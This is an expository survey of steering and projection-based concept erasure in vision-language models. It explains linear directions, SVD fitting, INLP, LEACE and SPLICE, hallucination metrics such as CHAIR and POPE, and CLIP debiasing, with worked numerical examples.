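# Steering and removing concept directions in vision-language models

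## Directions, subspaces and projection in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images together with text. Some of these models score how well a caption fits a picture, while others answer questions about a picture in full sentences. All of them turn their input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many concepts, such as the age of a face or the number of objects on a table, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers add or subtract vectors along these directions to try to strengthen, weaken or delete a concept without retraining the model. They have edited models in this way to reduce demographic bias, to stop them from naming objects that are not in the picture, and to change how much they rely on facts learned in training rather than on the image. An edit that changes the output as intended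 is useful, but it is harder to tell whether it also reveals how the model works. That depends on how the researchers found the direction and exactly what they did with it.

### Two kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, the best-known model for comparing images with texts. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has separate image and text encoders, each ending in a linear projection to the same number of dimensions, so images and captions become points in one shared space. The model scales both vectors to length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training batch of N image-text pairs has N² possible pairings. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers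 that of the N² − N false ones. CLIP does not generate text, so to classify a photograph, a user encodes one caption per candidate class and picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's.

A generative vision-language model writes text and consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early model of this kind built from CLIP's image encoder and an existing language model, Vicuna. Its encoder supplies a grid of vectors for different parts of the image rather than one vector for the whole. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, explains that such encoders cut the image into small squares, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, turn each square into a vector, and combine information across the vectors over several layers. Each square's vector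 therefore also holds some context from the rest of the image.

LLaVA's connector is a single matrix W that converts each patch vector into an image token, a vector of the same length as the embeddings that represent words at the language model's input. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about images. The successor LLaVA-1.5, which many editing experiments use, turns an image into 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. In the version *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, the connector expands each patch vector to 5,120 numbers. The language model then receives image tokens and text tokens in one sequence. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), a patch vector enters that sequence "like the embedding of any other token".

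The language model is a stack of layers, 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The model holds a vector at every position in the sequence, and each layer adds to it an update computed from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer. A 24-token question about a single image gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a sequence of 600 positions and therefore 19,200 hidden states, any of which a researcher can read or change. The hidden state at the last position after the last layer determines the scores for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

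Qwen3-VL-8B is a newer model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state (*Where Vision Becomes Text*, 2026). It differs from this scheme in two ways. Its connector compresses each 2-by-2 block of patch vectors into one image token. The model also feeds visual features from several depths of the vision encoder into several layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds three independent implementations of DeepStack among nine released models. If a researcher edits the image tokens only at the input, the visual features added later bypass the edit.

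### The linear representation hypothesis

Nearly all the edits rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its vector space. One can state it precisely with pairs of inputs that differ in one concept only. Let x show a clean kitchen and x′ the same kitchen dirty, and let f(x) be the vector that the model computes for x. The hypothesis holds for "clean to dirty" if

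f(x′) − f(x) = αv

for every such pair, with one fixed vector v and a number α that may differ from pair to pair. A stricter version requires the same α everywhere. The difference between them matters in practice, because adding a fixed vector to every state imitates the concept change correctly only under the stricter version. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) spells out the usual reading that makes editing possible: the length of a state's projection on v measures how strongly the concept is present, so the same direction serves to detect the concept and to change it.

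*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. For instance, language models place the days of the week on a circle, and one family of recurrent networks encodes a token's position in concentric shells. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because it leaves open which features are directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as equivalent.

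Lee and colleagues propose that a testable claim must name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. The choice of feature can greatly affect the result. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when predicting from hidden states whether a square held a black or a white stone. Accuracy rose to 99% when they predicted instead whether the stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

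The survey also distinguishes between representing a concept and using it. Decoding a concept from a hidden state shows that the model has formed a representation of it, but not that later layers use this representation to produce the answer. Only an intervention can test that, by changing the state along the concept's direction and checking whether the output changes in the corresponding way.

An additional problem with images is that one concept can look entirely different from case to case. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 vision encoders, including CLIP models, on ten concept changes. For the change from two to three, they used handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and patterns of dots. No two photographs differ in one concept alone, so within each of these settings they matched every image of "two" with an image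 of "three" to minimize the total distance between the matched vectors. They averaged the differences to get a direction and measured its cosine with a difference left out of the average. The cosine exceeded a baseline of random pairs in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within a setting, but in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests when the direction came from one setting and the pairs from another.

CLIP did better than most models. In the CLIP model for which Sonthalia and colleagues report values, the two-to-three direction passed in all twelve combinations of different settings, whereas an encoder trained on labelled images failed in eight of the twelve. But the CLIP model's average cosines ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting and from 0.08 to 0.29 across settings. The squared cosine is the share of a difference's squared length that lies along the direction, so 0.74 corresponds to about 55% and 0.29 to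 about 8%. Some of the rest must come from imperfect matching, since the paired images also differ in style, pose or background. Still, a researcher who fits a direction on one type of picture has little reason to assume it will work on another.

### Components, removal and steering

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and the length of a vector is the square root of its inner product with itself. A direction is a vector v of length 1. The inner product v·z is the component of a hidden state z along v, or how far z extends in that direction.

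Take z = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2.6. Projection removal subtracts exactly this much of v:

z − 2.6v = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08, 2) = (1.44, −1.08, 2).

The new vector has component 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0 along v. Steering adds a vector that the researcher has chosen beforehand, whatever the state happens to be. Steering with −2v gives

z − 2v = (3 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6, 2) = (1.8, −0.6, 2),

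which still has a component of 0.6.

The two results look alike in this example only because 2 is close to 2.6. A second state, (0.3, 0.4, 2), has a component of 0.5 along v. Removal subtracts 0.5v and again leaves nothing along v. Steering with −2v overshoots, giving (−0.9, −1.2, 2), with a component of −1.5. If v stood for "a dog is present", removal would erase the difference between the two states along v, whereas steering would keep that difference and shift both states towards "no dog". Making a model lose a distinction therefore requires removal, while pushing its behaviour one way requires steering. However, removal clears only the chosen direction, and other parts of the state may still carry information about the concept.

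One direction is often not enough. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. Suppose the columns of a matrix B are k such directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The projector P = BBᵀ gives the part of any state z that lies in the subspace, Pz. Removing that part leaves z − Pz = (I − P)z, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Repeating the removal has no further effect. For the single direction in the example, P = vvᵀ and Pz = 2.6v = (1.56, 2.08, 0). This part has squared length 6.76, which is 48% of the squared length of z, 14. Later experiments measure captured shares of this type for subspaces of rank 16 or 32.

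All of this depends on the inner product. Stretching the space along one axis can make orthogonal vectors no longer orthogonal, and it changes what is removed when a direction is projected out. Some theorists have proposed another inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. Steering along one such concept should then leave the others unchanged. But Lee and colleagues point out that the theory covers only the last layer of a language model, while most successful edits act on middle layers. They also note that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions, so finding that two concepts are orthogonal proves little.

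### Fitting a direction from pairs of states

To find a direction, researchers usually collect pairs of hidden states under two conditions, such as with a true and a false description of the same image, and compute the difference dᵢ for each pair i. There are three common ways to get a direction from these differences.

The simplest method is to average the differences, which gives the mean-difference vector. This vector equals the difference between the averages of the two sets of states, so it doesn't depend on how the states were paired.

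A singular value decomposition (SVD) extracts several directions. It factorises a matrix D, whose rows are the differences dᵢ, as D = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the total squared length of the differences lies along each. The first is the direction v that maximises the sum of (dᵢ·v)², and each later column maximises the same sum among directions orthogonal to all the earlier ones. *Nullu* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a method for reducing hallucination, removes the subspace spanned by the first few columns. The paper calls this procedure principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average first, but its equations apply the decomposition to the uncentred differences.

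Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Directions*, a study of how outdated text shifts a model's state, centre first: they subtract the average difference m from every dᵢ and decompose what remains. The following identity shows what this changes. For n pairs and any direction v,

Σ(dᵢ·v)² = n(m·v)² + Σ((dᵢ − m)·v)².

The first term on the right measures the shift that all pairs share, and the second measures how the pairs vary around it. An uncentred SVD maximises the sum of both terms, so a large common shift largely determines its first direction. Centring removes the first term from the fit.

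Three two-dimensional differences, (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), illustrate the effect of centring. Their average is (4, 0), and the uncentred SVD returns (1, 0) as its first direction, the same as the mean difference. After centring, the rows are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), and the first direction is (0, 1). This is at right angles to the shift that every pair has in common, so removing it leaves that shift intact. If the differences are instead (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0), the pairs all move the same way but by different amounts, and the centred SVD also returns (1, 0). Centring thus removes the constant part of the shift from the fit, but the fit still picks up the shift's direction to the extent that examples differ in how far they move along it. Centring the differences for the fit does not mean that the states edited later are centred too. Gong and colleagues fit their subspace on centred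 differences and then project the original, uncentred differences onto it.

### Editing states or editing weights

A researcher can apply a projection while the model runs by replacing the hidden state z at a chosen layer with (I − P)z. The program must repeat this for every token it edits, but it can limit the edit to certain positions or switch it off.

The alternative is to change the model's weights once. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Removing the subspace from the input first gives W(I − P)x, so storing W(I − P) in place of W has the same effect on every input, with no extra computation per answer. Storing (I − P)W instead removes the subspace from the layer's output. Yang and colleagues edit weights, and in their analysis the projection acts on the features that enter the edited matrix.

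Projecting the hidden state removes its component along v, whereas editing one weight matrix changes only what that matrix contributes. Each layer adds its result to the incoming hidden state, so any component along v already in that state remains after the weight edit. This is one reason researchers who edit weights commonly edit a range of layers.

### Measuring object hallucination

Much of the work on steering and removal aims to reduce object hallucination, in which a model names an object that is not in the image. Two measures recur in this research.

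CHAIR compares the objects in a model's free-form description of an image with a list of the objects the image contains. As Yang and colleagues define them, the sentence-level score CHAIR_S is the share of sentences that mention a hallucinated object, and the object-level score CHAIR_I is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. In practice, a "sentence" here is the whole description of one image. Lower scores are better for both.

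CHAIR rises with the length of the description. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one error, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance, although the model is equally reliable. The object-level score stays at 5% in this example, but it also rises if the model names objects less accurately as the caption gets longer. Yang, Zheng and colleagues limit captions to 64 new tokens in *Supplementary materials for Nullu*, and a group that allows several hundred will tend to find a higher score for the same model. CHAIR scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even within one paper a method can lower the score by making the model's captions shorter.

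POPE avoids the problem of length by using yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random (random setting), from objects that are frequent in the dataset (popular), or from objects that often occur with those in the picture (adversarial). Yang and colleagues use 500 images with six questions each for every setting. In their tests, the unedited LLaVA-1.5 answers 89.0% of the random questions correctly, 84.6% of the popular ones and 78.0% of the adversarial ones. This fits the suspicion that the model bases its answers partly on which objects usually appear together.

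Accuracy on POPE should be read alongside the other scores. MiniGPT-4, another generative model, answers "yes" to 97% of the questions about objects that are present, but in the random setting only 59% of all its "yes" answers are correct. These figures imply that it answers "yes" to about 83% of the questions, when the correct proportion is 50%. An edit that only made it answer "no" more often could therefore raise its accuracy without improving its perception of the image. POPE also covers only objects that someone asks about, while CHAIR covers those that a model mentions unprompted, so a method may do well on one and poorly on the other.

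Studies of hidden-state edits often compare their results with visual contrastive decoding. This method runs the model on the original image and on a distorted copy, then lowers the scores of words that remain likely with the distorted copy, without changing the hidden states.

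## Concept erasure: what removing a direction guarantees

Researchers developed projection removal on text before applying it to models like CLIP and LLaVA. They first used it to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, and later to stop classifiers from predicting a person's gender or race from a hidden state. The goal of this work, called concept erasure, is to change a set of vectors so that one concept can no longer be recovered from them, while leaving everything else unchanged.

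### The gender direction in word vectors

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an existing embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News. Such embeddings solve analogies by comparing the differences between vectors. In this one, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

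To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs such as she–he, her–his and daughter–son. They subtracted each pair's average from both of its word vectors and applied an SVD to the results. This leaves plus and minus half the difference for each pair, so the procedure amounts to an uncentred SVD of the ten differences. The first direction, g, accounted for most of their variance.

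The edit has two steps. "Neutralising" subtracts the component along g from the vector of every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescales the vector to length 1. "Equalising" adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differ only along g, so that a neutralised word such as "babysit" is equally similar to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component.

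After this edit, a neutral word has no component along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues already recognized "indirect bias", in which gender makes two neutral words similar to each other. "Receptionist" lay closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to g. Removing g eliminates that part of the similarity but leaves associations along other directions.

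Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original embedding, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups without labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

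These tests label each word by its position along the original he–she difference, so they show that the deleted component can mostly be predicted from the rest of the vector. This is less surprising because removing g changes the inner product of two words only by the product of their components along g. Over 327 occupations, these components averaged 0.08 in size, so the change for two typical occupations is about 0.006. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". In Gonen and Goldberg's view, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

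### Iterative nullspace projection

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose their word pairs by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, instead let classifiers find the directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. It bases its decision on the inner product w·x of a weight vector w with the input x.
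2. Remove the component along w from every vector. The classifier now gives all of them the same score and is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, remove its direction as well, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most frequent label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so all the removals combine into a single projection. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

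Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, after which a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance. Removing ten learned directions left a linear classifier with 54.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions from hand-picked word pairs. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. But a word's original bias still correlated with the share of biased words among its neighbours (0.734, down from 0.852), and a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

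One round is rarely enough, because the classifier's direction usually differs from the direction between the two group averages. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 1), but the second coordinate is so noisy that the classifier uses the first almost entirely. Removing (1, 0) leaves averages that differ by (0, 1), which the next classifier can use. Removing the direction of (2, 1) instead would have made the averages equal.

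Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested this shortcut in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection along the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the neighbourhoods of unrelated words less. But INLP scored better on a test of associations between names and stereotyped words.

### LEACE: an exact condition for linear erasure

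Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved when such an edit is complete. The edit is complete if the edited vector X "linearly guards" the concept's label Z, meaning that no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss function, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

They showed that this condition holds exactly when all groups have the same average vector. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average prediction. For a linear predictor, that average prediction equals the prediction at the group's average vector. If all groups share that vector, the predictor can do no better than a constant prediction. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor can achieve a lower loss than any constant by putting a small weight on the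 difference.

Equal averages are in turn the same thing as zero covariance between representation and concept, because for every entry Xᵢ and every group j

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]),

where Zⱼ is 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else.

Many edits meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

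r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its variance is 1 in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the concept. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the group averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the data. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

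r(x) = x − cδ, with c = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The number c measures how far x lies towards one of the groups, giving less weight to noisy directions. LEACE then subtracts c times the mean difference from x.

If two equally large groups have averages (11, 11) and (9, 9), then μ = (10, 10) and δ = (2, 2). If Σ is diagonal with entries 2 and 4, c is ½ for the first average and −½ for the second, so LEACE moves both to (10, 10). Plain projection removal along δ also makes the averages equal, but it sends both to (0, 0), moving them roughly ten times as far. The position the two groups share doesn't indicate which group a vector belongs to, so deleting it doesn't help erasure and may push a hidden state far outside the range that later layers normally receive. LEACE therefore moves states towards the mean and leaves the overall average unchanged.

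Whitening further reduces the change to the vectors. In this example, an orthogonal projection centred on the mean would equalise the averages with a mean squared change of 3, compared with 2.67 for LEACE. Orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point on a given line, but the condition fixes only the direction to remove, so LEACE can move the vectors onto a different line with a smaller mean squared change.

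### Decodable and used

Erasure can also be used to test whether a model uses a concept that a classifier can decode from its hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran this test on BERT for six grammatical and semantic properties of words. BERT is a language model that predicts words from their context on both sides. For each property, they trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states, removed the property with INLP, and had BERT predict the words from the edited states.

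Removing this many directions might hurt the model whichever ones they are, so the experiment included two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the true value of the property back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property was enough to explain the damage.

Four of the properties show the range of the results. Without any edit, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because its input included the word being predicted.

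| Property | Directions removed | Most frequent label | Linear classifier | Words correct, random removal | Words correct, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.4% | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 31.8% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 86.1% | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3% | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

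A classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. So both properties were easy to decode, but only part of speech mattered much to the output at this point in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target words and edited earlier layers, phrase boundaries did affect the predictions somewhat, most of all in layers 5 to 7.

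The method can fail by deleting much more than the target concept, as it clearly did with dependency labels (the grammatical relations between words). INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and random removal on that scale did almost as much damage. Even with the true labels restored, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, which needed to remove only 17 dimensions to erase the property. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds without fully erasing it. The conclusion about the model also changed, because INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

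They also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which gives the same guarantee but projects orthogonally, without whitening or correcting for the mean. They erased part of speech from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B and measured how many bits it needed per byte of text, where fewer is better. It needed 0.69 bits both unedited and after random erasure, 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after SAL. A predictor based only on token frequencies needs 2.90. Testing with SAL alone would therefore have led to a large overestimate of how much the model depends on part of speech. A drop in performance is evidence that the model used the erased concept, but only to the extent that the erasure left everything else intact.

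Some behaviours seem to depend on very few directions. For example, whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on a shared direction, although Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, find that different kinds of refusal also have distinct components.

### Recovery within groups and by nonlinear classifiers

LEACE's guarantee applies to averages over a whole dataset. Suppose that, along some direction, male nurses average 1 and female nurses −1, while male surgeons average −1 and female surgeons 1. With equal numbers in all four groups, the averages for men and women are both 0, so gender is linearly guarded across the dataset, but it is still easy to predict among nurses alone.

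This may help explain a result in Belrose and colleagues' test on short biographies. They erased gender from BERT's representations and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws the same distinction between guarding a concept globally and guarding it within each class of the main task.

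Groups with equal averages can also differ in the shape of their distributions. Suppose every vector in group A is the single number 0, while two thirds of those in group B are −1 and one third are 2. Both averages are 0, so the condition is met, but testing whether the number is zero separates the groups perfectly. Even the simple threshold "below −0.5 means B" is right in 83% of cases if the groups are equally large. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that, despite equal averages, a linear score can also remain informative as measured by AUROC, which is how well the score ranks members of one group above the other.

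A failed attempt to recover a concept is weak evidence that the concept is gone. On the word vectors that Ravfogel and colleagues edited, a nonlinear support vector machine with a radial kernel did no better than chance, but a small neural network reached 85.0%.

Full erasure would require the vector X and the concept Z to be statistically independent. LEACE only sets the covariance of X and Z to zero, while independence requires zero covariance between f(X) and g(Z) for all suitable functions f and g. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method based on a measure that sums the squares of these covariances over a rich class of functions. The method trains a sequence of small networks to lower this measure for the unwanted concept and keep it high for the main task. Earlier kernel methods mapped the vectors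 into one richer space and erased the concept linearly there, so a classifier that was nonlinear in that space could still find it. Akbari and colleagues report better protection against nonlinear classifiers than earlier methods, and less damage to the task when the vectors come from more capable language models. But their problem has no closed-form solution, and measuring low dependence on a sample gives weaker assurance than an exact formula.

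Nonlinear erasure has drawbacks. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), uses a projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions, and the fewer it keeps, the harder the concept is to recover. According to *MANCE* (2026), Obliviator's output can have fewer dimensions than its input. A separate classifier can still be trained on that output, but a model's next layer accepts only vectors of the original length. *MANCE* proposes an addition to existing erasers that limits side effects by restricting each edit to the region where natural representations lie.

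*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from the code and the concept's value. Giving the decoder a different value steers the vector. The guarantee of nonlinear erasure depends on the code being independent of the concept and the reconstruction being accurate, and a trained network achieves both only approximately. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

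### Reconstruction by later layers

The later layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so they may recover information that a linear edit has hidden. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new classifiers on the layers after it. When they edited one of the first seven layers and left the words visible, the edit reduced the later classifiers' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Edits to higher layers reduced it by 17 to 46 points. The network could use nonlinear traces in the edited states, and also the special marker tokens, which the researchers had not edited.

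Removing a concept from one layer doesn't show that the rest of the network works without it. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA in order, fitting each layer's eraser on states that had already passed through the edited layers below. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may miss information in the changed states. Even the sequential procedure removes only linear information at each step.

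### Damage to correlated concepts

In real data, concepts rarely vary independently. If most nurses in a dataset are women, the direction between the averages for men and women also encodes some information about profession, so removing it damages both gender and profession information. LEACE makes the smallest possible edit, but it doesn't account for which parts of the vector matter for a task.

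Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. Their method SPLICE, which later papers call SPLINCE, uses a projection P that satisfies

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

where Σ_xz is the covariance of the vectors with the unwanted concept and Σ_xy their covariance with the task label. Among all projections that satisfy both, SPLICE picks the one that changes the vectors least. If the two covariances point in the same direction, no such projection exists, because P would have to delete and preserve the same thing.

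Holstege and colleagues also prove that the extra condition makes no difference in the common case where someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE, SAL and SPLICE then lead to the same predictions, because they remove the same directions and the new classifier compensates for their other differences. The choice between them matters when the model stays frozen, for example when researchers edit hidden states to learn how a model works.

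They tested this on Llama models continuing sentences about people in various jobs. They estimated how strongly the odds of "he" over "she" depended on a job's stereotype and on factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In the unedited Llama 2 7B, each additional point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59, and each additional point on the factual score multiplied them by 15.71. A factor of 1 would mean no influence. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all reduced the stereotype factor to between 0.79 and 0.85. The factual factor fell to 5.90 with SAL and 12.14 with LEACE, but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE.

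That last number shows that a method can preserve a covariance without preserving behaviour. SPLICE deletes part of the signal that carried the covariance with the task and then has to restore that covariance in full, which would explain why it amplifies what is left. Something similar happened when Holstege and colleagues applied it to the raw pixels of face photographs, removing smiles while preserving glasses in a sample where the two strongly correlated. SPLICE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without. In the language models, Holstege and colleagues edited only the last layer. They report that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, where most steering and removal takes place.

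## Removing demographic bias from CLIP embeddings

Projection removal suits CLIP because the model's decisions depend only on inner products between its output vectors, called embeddings. Suppose a unit vector g points from "female" to "male". For an image embedding x and a text embedding t, both of length 1, the cosine similarity splits into two parts:

x·t = (x·g)(t·g) + similarity along all other directions.

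Suppose the caption "a photo of a doctor" has a component of 0.1 along the gender direction g and "a photo of a nurse" has −0.1, while a picture of a man has 0.3 and a picture of a woman has −0.3. The product of the caption and image components adds 0.03 to the man's similarity with "doctor" and subtracts 0.03 from the woman's. If the two pictures otherwise match the caption equally well, a search for doctors ranks the man first. The product also skews classification, favouring "nurse" over "doctor" by 0.06 for the woman's picture. Removing g from the captions alone makes the product zero for every image.

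### Directions from biased prompts

In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022), Berg, Hall and colleagues decided against editing embeddings to remove bias, citing Gonen and Goldberg's finding that gender bias remains in the distances between word embeddings even after they have been "neutralised".

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, returned to projection and edited only the text embeddings. They described the unwanted attribute in prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put the prompts' embeddings into the columns of a matrix A, and multiplied each caption's embedding by

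P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

This is the projection I − P from before, written for columns that need not be orthogonal. It removes everything the prompts span, including what they have in common. In a test on hair colour, one class caption had a cosine of 0.83 with the male prompt and 0.78 with the female prompt. The bias is the difference of 0.05. But P₀ also removes the caption's component along the average of the two prompts, which doesn't favour either gender. The cosines imply that this component accounts for at least 65% of the caption's squared length.

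Chuang and colleagues therefore added a calibration step. They collected pairs of prompts that should become identical once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". They then looked for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ while bringing the two members of each pair together:

minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/n) Σ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²,

where n is the number of pairs. The solution first shrinks the directions in which the pairs differ and then applies P₀. If σ is the singular value of such a direction in the matrix of differences, its component shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + λσ²/n). When λσ²/n is 9, for example, a tenth of the component remains.

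They tested both versions on two datasets. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model had to classify by hair colour. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and unwanted attribute, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, plain projection raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 48.1% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 75.9% to 61.4% on CelebA. Calibration raised it to 74.0% on Waterbirds and 82.2% on CelebA. The CelebA result for plain projection may be a copying error, because the same three figures also appear in the results table for another model and dataset.

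Chuang and colleagues tested debiasing in image search with queries such as "a photo of an evil person", which should not favour any group. For the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, debiasing reduced the gender skew among the first 1,000 results from 0.206 to 0.102. The score is logarithmic, so this means the more frequent gender's share of the results fell from about 61% to 55%. For the larger ViT-L/14, the skew hardly changed (0.206 to 0.200).

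### Single coordinates or a subspace

Another approach is to find the individual coordinates that carry the bias. Selective feature imputation (SFID), a 2024 method, trains a random forest to predict an attribute such as gender from the embeddings. It then takes the 100 coordinates that the forest relies on most and replaces each with its average over images that the forest classifies with low confidence.

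Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, questioned this approach on three grounds, using the 512-dimensional embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32. The first was that the same coordinates encode several attributes. On FairFace, a dataset of face photographs, 37 of the top 100 coordinates for gender were also in the top 100 for race, and 31 were in the top 100 for age. Age and race shared 20, about as many as two random sets of 100 would, so this evidence is weaker than the paper suggests when it describes severe entanglement.

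The coordinates most important for gender vary between datasets. Only 40 of the top 100 gender coordinates on FairFace were in the top 100 on FACET, a dataset of people in different occupations. That is twice the overlap expected by chance, but if SFID chose its coordinates using FairFace, it would still replace many wrong ones on FACET.

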